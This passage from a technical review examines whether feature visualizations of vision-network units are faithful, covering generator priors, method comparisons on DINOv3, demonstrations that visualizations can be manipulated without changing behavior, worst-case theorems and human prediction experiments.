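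Wang and Ponce consider two explanations for sites that respond to such different pictures. A site might respond to several unrelated things, or to one local feature that appears in both pictures. They favor the local feature but allow that some responses may combine unrelated things. Average similarities cannot show which explanation is correct for any particular site.

The study also does not isolate the effect of realism. The researchers point out that DeePSim and BigGAN also differ in architecture, training objective and the kind of features their codes represent. Both generators learned from ImageNet, so some of what their images share could come from those photographs.

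### Three methods on the same DINOv3 features

Zhou and colleagues compared visualization methods on 100 learned features of DINOv3. MACO works without a trained generator, *Diffexplainer* searches the text input of a diffusion model, and the researchers' own method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without text.

1. The process starts from random noise.
2. The diffusion model predicts the finished image to which the current noisy image would lead.
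3. The model also takes its usual step, which removes a little of the noise.
4. The predicted finished image enters DINOv3, and backpropagation computes how to change the noisy image so that the feature's activation rises.
5. The method adds a small change in that direction and returns to step 2, until no noise remains.

In step 4, DINOv3 receives a prediction of the clean image because its response to heavy noise would be a poor guide. The researchers also turn off the extra change whenever the activation exceeds a set cap, which keeps the activation from going far beyond the intended level. Their diffusion model was trained on ImageNet.

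In theory, EnergyDPS draws samples from the distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x)), whereas MACO searches for a single best image. The two could disagree even if they ranked images the same way, because the best image can be unlike a typical sample. For example, in a bell-shaped distribution over 10,000 dimensions, the most probable point is the center, yet nearly every sample lies about 100 standard deviations from it.

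Zhou and colleagues tuned the three methods to reach similar activations. This means the methods can't be ranked by activation strength, but the content of their images can be compared more fairly, because content can change with activation. For one feature, EnergyDPS images with low activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. Images with high activations consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. If one generator had supplied a weakly activating image and another a strongly activating one, the difference between court and ball could easily have been mistaken for a difference between generators.

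Two sets of images with the same average activation can still differ. The researchers compare two ways of reaching the same average. One keeps only images whose activation is above a threshold, much like choosing top photographs, and the other reweights all images smoothly by their activation. Thresholding never stays closer to the original distribution than smooth weighting does, and it favors images just above the threshold. In their toy problem, for an average activation of 7, thresholding moved the distribution by 0.62 and smooth weighting by 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1.

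Comparing images for the 100 features by eye, the researchers found that EnergyDPS, MACO and the top ImageNet photographs tended to show related patterns, such as eye-like shapes, mesh or candles. The images from *Diffexplainer* often showed something else. MACO's agreement with the photographs is more informative than EnergyDPS's because MACO has no trained generator that could have supplied the pattern, whereas EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs. The paper has no numerical measure of shared content like the one used for DeePSim and BigGAN.

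It does measure image quality, but the ranking depends on the measure. *Diffexplainer* scored below MACO on QualiCLIP. On NRQM, a second automatic measure, it scored 6.75, almost the same as EnergyDPS at 6.78 and well above MACO at 4.49. People also rated EnergyDPS highest in a small study. None of these scores shows whether two methods found the same feature.

Disagreement between methods can also come from the unit. For one neuron in DINOv3, the photographs that activated it most had little in common, and the three methods gave very different pictures. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. To test this more widely, they had the language model GPT-5.4 rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly four EnergyDPS images of the same neuron or learned feature shared a concept. The average was 2.24 for 100 random neurons and 2.90 for 100 random learned features. Both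 groups used the same generator, so the generator alone cannot explain the difference.

### What a text prompt leaves out

Zhou and colleagues blame *Diffexplainer*'s odd results on the prompt, because many hidden features respond to something that has no name, such as a particular curve or texture.

Augustin and colleagues had reached a similar view for practical reasons. Writing a prompt for a neuron requires already knowing what it responds to, which is what the search is meant to determine. They also consider text guidance too imprecise for many tasks.

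Vocabulary is only part of the limitation, because *Diffexplainer* adjusts lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt and need not correspond to any real word. But it also draws new starting noise at every step, so that the finished prompt will work with any noise. This favors content that the text input controls regardless of the noise. *Diffexplainer* probably can't control details that depend mainly on the noise, which may include the exact position of an edge.

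The fixed part of the prompt also biases the images. Zhou and colleagues began every prompt with "photo of", and *Diffexplainer* suggests beginning with "the shape of" to find which shapes activate a feature. A texture detector might then yield shapes simply because the prompt specified them.

*DEXTER* is more restrictive because it searches only real words. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, its best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, and the researchers describe the search as unstable, so poor optimization may partly explain the low activation.

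*DEXTER* itself reports success with features in the layer just before a classifier's output. In one example, the five most active features for the dog sled category all respond, according to earlier annotations, to things that merely accompany a sled, and the generated images and words reflected this. These features contribute directly to the choice of a category, so they may be easier to name than features in the middle of a network. Success near the output is therefore compatible with failure in the middle.

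For features in that last hidden layer, *Diffexplainer* also changes the search target. Because such a feature often contributes to several categories, the method rewards the score of one chosen category as well as the feature's activation. The resulting image shows what activates the feature in the context of that category, and may differ from the image the feature would yield alone.

It is harder to argue that *Diffexplainer*'s images are unfaithful given the strong activations they produced in the DINOv3 comparison. They activated the wing-like feature even more strongly than EnergyDPS's images did. Something in them must activate that feature, perhaps a wing-like contour in an otherwise unrelated scene or a second cause that the other methods missed. The images' unfamiliar subject is a reason to test them, for instance by erasing regions one at a time, but not enough reason to dismiss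 them.

### Changing only the prior

DeePSim and BigGAN differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their images differ. The experiment in which Zhou and colleagues also rewarded images for matching a text comes closer to changing the prior alone, although they designed it to show the danger of adding a second goal. The text described a great white shark under water. With f(x) as the match and η as its weight, the search favored images with a high value of

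log p(x) + η·f(x) + β·s(x)

The first two terms do not involve the unit. Their sum equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of a new prior proportional to p(x)·exp(η·f(x)). Raising η therefore has the same effect as switching to a generator that is more likely to produce sharks, while the diffusion model, the sampling method and the feature stay the same.

As described earlier, the subject of the images changed greatly while the activation stayed near 17. The researchers also replaced the text with a reference photograph and rewarded images for matching its pixels. Stronger rewards made the images look more like the photograph, while the activation again stayed nearly constant.

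The series could also help identify the real cause of the unit's response, since whatever stays in the picture from the weakest shark preference to the strongest is a good candidate. The researchers emphasize how much changed but do not analyze what stayed.

They also replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces and visualized the same DINOv3 features.

| Method | Quality (QualiCLIP) | Quality (NRQM) |
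|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS, trained on ImageNet | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, trained on faces | 0.479 | 6.74 |
| MACO | 0.423 | 4.49 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the results, and that a visualization should be read relative to the prior behind it. The advice is sound, but the table supports it only weakly. The drop is clear on one measure and almost absent on the other, and a sharp picture of a face could score well on both even if the feature responds to candles. The researchers did not compare the two images of each feature to look for a common pattern, which would have tested faithfulness directly. They also do not report the activations that the face model reached.

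A further experiment shows that guiding the diffusion model toward a feature moves its images away from what it draws by default. The researchers generated 2,000 images at each of several guidance strengths for a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, and measured how far each set was from a set of unguided images. The distance was 0.3 for a second unguided set, and 30, 49 and 65 for guided sets with average activations of about 6, 10 and 16. These distances don't show whether the images changed because they contained hearts or because of side effects of the guidance.

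### When every generator prefers natural images

Comparing generators cannot reveal a bias they all share. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favor plausible content and miss evidence that looks unnatural but matters to the model. If a unit responds to fine speckle and neither BigGAN nor an ImageNet diffusion model readily draws speckle, both may produce images of a smooth curve that explains only part of the unit's activation, and their agreement would make this incomplete explanation look more convincing.

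MACO only partly solves the problem, because holding each frequency at the strength typical of photographs also rules out images with unusually strong fine detail. Finding such images requires a search over unrestricted pixels, even if the result is hard to interpret.

Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to avoid mistaking human preferences or the quirks of one architecture for properties of a neuron. This is practical for artificial units. On one H100, a processor for AI work, Zhou and colleagues needed 48 seconds per image with MACO, 96 with EnergyDPS and 217 with *Diffexplainer*. Making one image with each method therefore takes about six minutes per unit, or ten hours for 100 units.

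## Can a visualization misrepresent how a unit responds to photographs?

An image can show something that activates a unit and still give a wrong idea of how the unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated how far visualizations can mislead in this way. They tested visualizations made without a trained generator, using the *Feature Visualization* method, which adjusts an image's frequency components. Their measurements therefore don't carry over directly to generated images, but much of their reasoning does.

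They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualizations without changing the unit's behavior on relevant test data. The picture then depends on something besides the behavior. Their formal definition describes the reverse case, calling a method m unreliable if there are two units u and v that behave differently but have the same visualization, m(u) = m(v). In that case, nobody can infer the behavior from the picture.

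### Changing the visualizations while keeping the behavior

Geirhos and colleagues altered two trained ImageNet classifiers to change their units' visualizations. In Inception-V1, they replaced the visualizations across the last layer, so that each output unit produced the picture for another category. They could also make units produce arbitrary pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*. In ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of one middle layer nearly the same visualization.

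| | Inception-V1 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations after the change | Those of other units | Nearly identical for 512 units |
| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | 68.744% (originally 69.146%) | Unchanged |
| Same prediction as the original network, new photographs of ImageNet categories | 9,952 of 10,000 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Same prediction as the original network, photographs of other objects | 5,797 of 5,878 | 5,878 of 5,878 |

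The drop in accuracy for Inception-V1 is about 200 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the behavior stayed the same, because a network can make different mistakes at the same rate. The last two rows are stronger evidence because they compare predictions photograph by photograph.

The new pictures are accurate in one sense, because a unit that yields the *Mona Lisa* after the change does respond strongly to that synthetic image. They are misleading because ordinary photographs don't trigger this response, so someone who relied on them would predict poorly how the unit responds to photographs.

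Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise still produced nearly identical images for the units of the altered ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also made the alteration work on a robustly trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%.

These demonstrations prove that a visualization can misrepresent a unit's behavior, but they do not show how often this happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company that hides part of its model's behavior from a regulator, and say they don't know whether such a case could become realistic. They expect that people could easily detect any particular manipulation once they knew about it. Still, they conclude that an outside auditor should not rely on feature visualizations of a model that someone else trained.

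### A check for unaltered networks

Geirhos and colleagues then studied an ordinary Inception-V1. Photographs of the same category should activate some of the same units as the network processes them, since all cats have paws and all airplanes have wings. If a visualization of the cat unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of those units too. The researchers checked this with three comparisons in every layer.

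1. It compares the layer's activations for two photographs of the same category, such as two cats. Their similarity, s, is the most one can expect from a good visualization.
2. It compares the activations for photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an airplane. Their similarity, d, serves as the baseline for unrelated images.
3. It compares the activations for a photograph of a cat and a visualization of the cat unit, which gives the similarity v.

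The score for the layer is then

(v − d) / (s − d)

so 1 means that the visualization is as similar to the photographs as they are to one another, and 0 means that it is only as similar as a photograph of something else. If s were 0.50, d were 0.30 and v were 0.32, for example, the score would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1.

The researchers measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from lowest to highest and ignores their size. This is sensible because synthetic images made without a generator can produce much larger activations than photographs do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reported that they were almost always about ten times as large.

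The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, meaning that a visualization of a category was about as similar to photographs of that category as photographs of unrelated things were. The score rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same overall result.

The low scores in the earliest layers are not a serious problem, because a visualization can have unusual colors or edges and still show the right object. The middle layers matter more, since researchers have described their units as responding to parts of objects. The rise in later layers is less reassuring than it looks, because the search maximizes an output unit that takes its input from the last hidden layers, which makes some similarity there almost guaranteed. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that similar activations in late layers can arise in different ways.

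A visualization that showed only what activates the cat unit would be useful but could score below 1, because it would leave out the sofas and carpets that can add to the similarity between two photographs of cats. This cannot easily explain scores near 0 in the middle layers, where paws and ears should make the visualization more similar to a cat than a pizza is.

One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the visualizations fail simply because they differ from the images the network learned from. The researchers recomputed s and d with two other collections of photographs, one with new pictures of ImageNet categories and one with objects from outside those categories. In both, photographs of the same category were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An unfamiliar subject therefore doesn't explain the failure on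 its own, but an unnatural appearance might, because both collections consist of real photographs.

Reducing the activation does not make the images look natural either. *Exemplary Natural Images* describes visualizations made by stopping the search once the image activated a unit about as strongly as photographs did. These visualizations looked no more like photographs than the usual ones, had much less color contrast, and showed hardly anything meaningful.

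Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but they tested only one visualization method on the output units of one network. They used ten randomly chosen categories, with ten visualizations of each, because they estimated that comparing every category with every other would take about 1,800 years of computing. They chose output units because each unit's category shows what it should respond to. Checking hidden units would require another reference, such as the photographs that activate each unit most.

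### Why a high score is not enough

Although a low score is a reason to distrust a visualization, a misleading visualization can also score high. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to the grass, and its visualization shows a realistic cow on a meadow. The image would pass the check because it would activate every layer much as photographs of cows do. Yet a reader would probably take the unit for a cow detector, even though the cow was added by the image generator and has nothing to do with the unit's response.

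*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a version of the check to a method that also uses no generator. Its search starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for an image x with a high value of

s(x) − λ·‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

where s(x) is the unit's activation, a(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, and λ sets how strongly the search penalizes departures from the photograph. The search also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step. Conventional visualizations again scored poorly. The accentuated photographs scored well, and on average their activations were even more similar to those of natural photographs than the natural photographs' activations were to one another. Without the penalty, the similarity fell toward that of conventional visualizations.

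An image can score higher than real photographs just by being typical, so a higher score isn't especially good evidence. Suppose each cat photograph's activations are the sum of a part that all cats share and an equally variable part of its own. Two photographs would then have a correlation of 1/2, while an image with only the shared part would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each photograph. The image would score higher than the photographs whether or not the unit under study responds to what cats have in common.

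In the same paper, a photograph of an iguana suppressed the school bus unit. When the researchers accentuated that unit in the photograph, the picture still changed considerably, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend fading out the changes wherever the original photograph did not contribute to the unit's activation.

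Aiming directly for photograph-like activations creates a related problem. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), which also works without a trained generator, adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference photographs. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches of photographs most relevant to it. Görgün and colleagues point out that this can copy irrelevant content. If most birds in the references stand on grass, a visualization of a unit that responds to beaks may also show grass.

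To prevent this, they multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit, so the images depend on how accurate that estimate is. A good score on the check would also be weaker evidence for this method than for others, because the method optimizes something close to what the check measures.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong prior knowledge about a unit, no method that shows only the images with the highest and lowest activation can guarantee correct predictions for other images.

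Suppose images differ only in a number x from 0 to 1, such as the share of the picture covered by fur. One unit has activation f(x), which stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. Another has activation g(x), which rises steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there.

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

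Neither function ever decreases, and both reach their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1. The two units can therefore have the same visualizations: an image without fur for the lowest activation and an image full of fur for the highest. But at x = 0.5, one unit is inactive and the other is fully active.

A reader who has only these visualizations must make the same prediction, p, for both units at x = 0.5. The error is p for f and 1 − p for g, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. Someone who knew only that the activations range from 0 to 1 could predict 0.5 for every image and never be wrong by more than 0.5, so seeing the two images does not reduce the worst-case error. The reader also cannot reliably tell whether the activation at x = 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

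The argument also holds for functions without flat stretches. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both keep rising from x = 0 to x = 1, so each has a single minimum and a single maximum, but they still differ by 0.998 at x = 0.5.

The general theorem applies to any unit and any way of reading its visualization. There is always a unit with the same extremes whose activation the reader will get wrong by at least half its range on at least one input. This holds for neural networks because a large enough network can compute functions like f and g exactly. It also holds if the reader knows that the activation never falls as x grows, as in the example.

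Knowing more about the unit can reduce the error that the theorem makes unavoidable. If the reader knows that the activation curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, this error shrinks from half the range to a quarter. A strict enough limit on how steeply the activation can change may also help. If the activation is a straight line in a single variable, the two extremes determine it completely.

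When pictures vary in two ways, visualizations can be ambiguous even if units respond linearly. Suppose one unit's activation equals the amount of lawn mower in a picture, and another's equals 1 minus the amount of snow. Both activations are 1 for a mower without snow and 0 for snow without a mower, so the same two pictures can represent both units. But for a mower in the snow, the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.

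These results all concern worst-case guarantees. Visualizations could still be useful on average if training mostly produces units of one kind. For example, if nine out of ten units behaved like g, a reader who always predicted 1 at x = 0.5 would be right nine times out of ten. The theorem is therefore compatible with experiments in which people predict units better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often training produces them. They found that people predicted units better when the search path bent less at its start (rank correlation −0.36 across 84 units), though another measure of bending showed no relation (0.02). They consider visualizations useful for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

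Showing images with intermediate activations would address part of the problem, because a single measurement at x = 0.5 can distinguish f from g. Zhou and colleagues produced such images by raising a feature's activation step by step, and the pictures changed from tennis courts to tennis balls. They argue that the strongest activations can therefore overemphasize one of several things a feature responds to. But photographs vary in thousands of ways, so a handful of intermediate images still leaves most of a unit's selectivity unknown.

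### What a generator changes

A generator can correct one kind of misrepresentation and leave another untouched. The following activations are invented.

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine speckle | 30 | 30 |
| Lawn mower | 10 | 10 |
| Tractor | 9 | 1 |
| Teacup | 0 | 0 |

An unrestricted pixel search would return the speckle for both units, which would be little help in predicting their responses to photographs. A search through a generator that cannot draw speckle would return the lawn mower, which is more useful because, of the things that photographs show, lawn mowers activate both units most strongly. But the picture would be the same for both units, even though one responds to tractors almost as strongly as to lawn mowers and the other hardly responds to tractors.

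The generator narrows the set of possible images, but the visualization still shows only the maximum over that set. The theorem's argument still applies, because f and g could also describe two units' activations over the images the generator can draw.

A generator might also make visualizations harder to manipulate, because the demonstrated manipulations relied on clear differences between visualizations and photographs. In the robustly trained ResNet-50, the two activated units at more similar levels, and the manipulation slightly reduced accuracy, which it had not done in the ordinary ResNet-50. If generated images were indistinguishable from photographs, nobody could change a network's response to one without changing its response to the other. Even then, the visualizations would not be fully trustworthy, because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, people can manipulate natural exemplars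 too.

Realistic generated images can activate a network differently from photographs. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) examined the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network trained to recognize scenes. For each of 793 photographs, they generated one image from a text listing the objects in the photograph and another from a text and the photograph. They used two versions of Stable Diffusion. These images are not feature visualizations, because they were generated without searching for high activations.

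The researchers had established labels, such as "desk" or "cars", for 24 neurons. They compared each neuron's activation for photographs that contained the labeled object with its activation for the generated counterparts. The photograph produced the higher activation in 65.7% of comparisons with images made from text alone and in 74.0% of comparisons with images also based on the photograph. A missing or badly drawn object could account for part of this difference, but additional tests suggested that simple blurring or image compression could not explain all of it.

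Sen Sarma and colleagues also report a much larger but less convincing effect. Among neurons that a photograph had activated to at least 80% of their maximum, the photograph produced a stronger response than the image made from text 95.9% of the time. But this selection favors the photograph, because it includes only neurons that the photograph activates unusually strongly. Another photograph of the same kind of scene would probably also have produced a weaker response in most of these comparisons.

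Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualization method, but no published study appears to have applied it to images made with a trained generator. Such images would probably score better than conventional visualizations, because generators learn to produce images with the textures and objects of photographs. For the 2016 method, a good score would partly result from the generator's training, which rewarded it for reproducing the features that a network computes from photographs.

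A fair test would therefore need to isolate the generator's contribution. For the cat unit, researchers could have the same generator draw ordinary cats without any search and run the check on those images too. If the ordinary cats scored as high as the images from the search, the score would provide little evidence about the unit. A low score for the images from the search would be more informative, because it would show that the network processes them differently from photographs even though they look natural.

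The image of the cow on the meadow would also pass this version of the check, so researchers would still need to edit the image to expose the problem.

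## Do visualizations made without a generator help people predict a unit's response?

A visualization that partly misrepresents a unit can still be useful if it helps people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Several research groups have tested this by showing people reference images for a unit and then asking them about photographs they had not seen. All the synthetic images in these experiments came from searches without a trained generator, so the results are only indirect evidence about images made with one.

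### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues introduced the most widely used test. They studied hidden channels of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet.

1. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and on the other side nine that activate it weakly. The references are either synthetic images made with the *Feature Visualization* method or ImageNet photographs.
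2. In the middle are two new photographs. One comes from those that activate the unit most, and the other from those that activate it least.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they expect to activate the unit more strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen then shows the correct answer.

This is a forced-choice task, meaning the participant must pick one of the two photographs even when unsure. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

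In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner on average. Without any references, they did little better than guessing.

The gap is larger than ten points suggest, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. The share of correct answers is then

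c = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2c − 1

Under this simple model, people had to guess in 36% of trials with synthetic images (k = 0.64) and in 16% with photographs (k = 0.84).

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many references people saw.

| References | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | About 65% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

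People did better with photographs than with synthetic images in these and the two other arrangements tested. Extra photographs raised their scores by 18 percentage points, while extra synthetic images raised them by only about 7, possibly because photographs differ in many irrelevant ways, so what they share stands out. Scores with synthetic images were also ten points lower than with the same arrangement in the first experiment, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

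Photographs were more helpful than visualizations in most layers, from early ones that detect stripes and colors to late ones that detect parts of objects. Experience with vision networks made no significant difference. Using units that the *Feature Visualization* team had picked for being easy to interpret didn't help much either. This is evidence against the suspicion that published examples make the method look much better than it is, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

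Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret. The references for units that people predicted well tended to show clear shapes or parts of objects, while those for difficult units often had little in common. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

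### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The two photographs in the middle come from the same collection as the photographic references, and the correct one was selected in the same way as the strongly activating references. A participant can therefore do well by choosing whichever photograph looks more like the references, without working out what the unit detects. This works less well with synthetic images because they don't look like photographs.

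Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to help people understand how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images see it as an advantage that these images don't have to look natural, since this supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit detects. If so, the synthetic images should have helped people more.

This is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't settle which kind of reference more accurately shows what causes the response. In the earlier example of the unit that responds to grass, someone who thinks it detects cows will still choose a cow on a meadow over a kitchen. A generated image could therefore lead to the right choice even if the generator had added the cow.

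### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which both choices show the same photograph.

1. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit.
2. They covered part of it with a square of 90 × 90 pixels, filled with the average color of the pixels underneath, and measured the unit's activation for every possible position of the square.
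3. They kept the copy with the lowest activation and the copy with the highest.

The participant sees the original photograph, both copies and nine reference images, and tries to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly. In effect, the participant has to work out which part of the photograph the unit needs.

This tests causal understanding because someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when the cause disappears. General resemblance to the references also helps less, since the two copies differ only in what the square hides. Synthetic images should have an advantage here if they isolate the cause.

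The researchers tested five conditions with 50 crowd workers in each, again using Inception-V1.

| Reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | About 67% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so a lack of effort or understanding is unlikely to explain the low scores.

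People without references could beat chance because the photograph contains clues. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always picking the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gives about 63% correct answers, as does always picking the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area. References of any kind therefore improved on these simple rules by only about four points.

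Photographs no longer had the large lead they had in the earlier task. The different participants don't explain the change, because the researchers had repeated the earlier task with crowd workers and again found photographs more helpful. The change fits the suspicion that resemblance accounted for part of the photographs' lead. But if synthetic images isolate causes better than photographs do, they should have had an advantage in the new task, and they did not.

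The task may be too insensitive to show a difference between the two kinds of reference, so the result is not strong evidence that they are equally good. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points. Even blurring the photographs, which points directly to the most important patch, did not raise accuracy. The square also had a fixed size, so it could not always cover exactly the part of the image that caused the response.

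How much the task reveals depends on what the two squares hide. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and one person understands this while another thinks it responds to dogs in general.

| Choice | Believes "dogs' eyes" | Believes "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| A dog or a kitchen | Right | Right |
| A dog with its eyes covered or with the sky behind it covered | Right | Right |
| A dog with its eyes covered or with its paws covered | Right | Has to guess |

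Only the last choice distinguishes between the two beliefs. When researchers place the second square where it leaves the activation highest, it will often cover the background, as in the middle row. In many trials, people may therefore not have needed the precise knowledge that synthetic images are supposed to provide.

Accuracy also varied greatly between units. People did well on one unit whose references shared a yellow and black pattern, but were near or slightly above chance on most. They tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

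### Nine networks and harder choices

Both of these studies used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task that used two different photographs, this time with nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable weights. Most were trained on about one million ImageNet photographs, and two were trained on 400 million images with captions.

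The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 crowd workers. About 76,000 of these passed all the quality checks, one of which excluded people who failed obvious trials. Around 30 people judged each unit.

Neither the size of the network nor the amount of training data improved people's predictions. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and slightly lower for the newer designs than for GoogLeNet. There was reason to expect larger networks and more training data to help, because a network with more units has less need to use one unit for several unrelated features, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

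Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made synthetic images only for the seven convolutional networks. The other two networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. The researchers chose not to use an existing visualization method for transformers because they could not find a good justification for one of its steps.

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in all seven networks. Synthetic images also tended to be less helpful for networks that classify more accurately. Units in those networks may be harder to visualize, but the trend may also be partly due to the visualization method, which its developers had refined mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of search steps and the variety of the images for each network, but could not revisit all the other choices.

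Synthetic images helped people considerably more with a robustly trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that activation maximization produces more recognizable images in robust networks. Among the other convolutional networks, only GoogLeNet had comparable results. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than synthetic images.

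The most important result is that people did much worse when the choices were harder. In the earlier trials, the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. The researchers repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with the same references but slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones.

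A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit unusually strongly, but in a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 would activate it even more. People who had seen synthetic images could therefore recognize the most extreme cases but predict little else about the unit's selectivity. The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues allows for such failures, and the experiment shows that they occur in practice.

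The less extreme photographs might activate the unit for a different reason, which would make the references irrelevant. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel checked how activations are distributed across photographs and found a single peak with a smooth tail, with no separate group of strongly activating photographs. But different causes can produce overlapping activations, so a smooth distribution doesn't rule out a change like the earlier one from tennis courts to tennis balls. If such a change explains the drop in accuracy, the references still failed to show an important part of what the unit responds to.

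### MACO and output units

Newer methods without a generator have done better than the one these studies tested. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) compared the older method with their own, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*.

They used the task with covered photographs and three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Each of the 174 participants saw *Feature Visualization* images, images from one of two versions of MACO, or no reference images. In one version of MACO, a mask made the less important parts of the image transparent. The units were the output units for 19 categories, such as llama, broccoli and cowboy boot.

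Fel and colleagues report the results as differences in log-odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Adding d to the log-odds multiplies the odds by eᵈ. The last column shows what each difference would mean if the group without references had been right 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

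| References | Log-odds compared with no references | Accuracy if the baseline were 60% |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* images | +0.26 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with the mask | +0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without the mask | +0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than no references and better than the older method. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other. People found the vision transformer harder to predict than the other two networks.

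Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks when the older method does not. But their analysis assumes that each method's benefit is the same on all three networks. An alternative statistical model that let the benefit differ between networks fitted the data almost as well, after a penalty for its extra complexity. The study is therefore good evidence that MACO helps on average, but much weaker evidence of how its benefit differs between networks.

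The researchers also changed where the second square goes. In a pilot study that used the original placement, people without references were right 83% of the time, because the second square often covered only background. In the main study, the second square covered an object of another category or a different part of the same object, which made the task more like choosing between a dog's eyes and its paws.

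But the output units make the task easier to solve without detailed knowledge of the unit. If the references for the llama unit are recognizable as llamas, a participant will usually know to keep the llama visible. Showing the word "llama" might have worked as well. The hidden units in the earlier studies have no such names, so MACO's success does not show that it would have helped with them.

The study also had no group that saw photographs, so it shows that MACO improves on an older kind of synthetic image but not that it works as well as photographs. Fel and colleagues cite the finding that photographs are more useful, and they recommend combining feature visualizations with other methods.

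### VITAL and the difference between rating and predicting

The main human study of VITAL did not ask people to predict anything. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 participants three other tasks:

- rating from 1 to 5 how well a visualization of an output unit matched a given word
- rating from 1 to 5 how well a visualization of a hidden unit matched photographs that strongly activate it
- describing a visualization of an output unit in a word or short phrase

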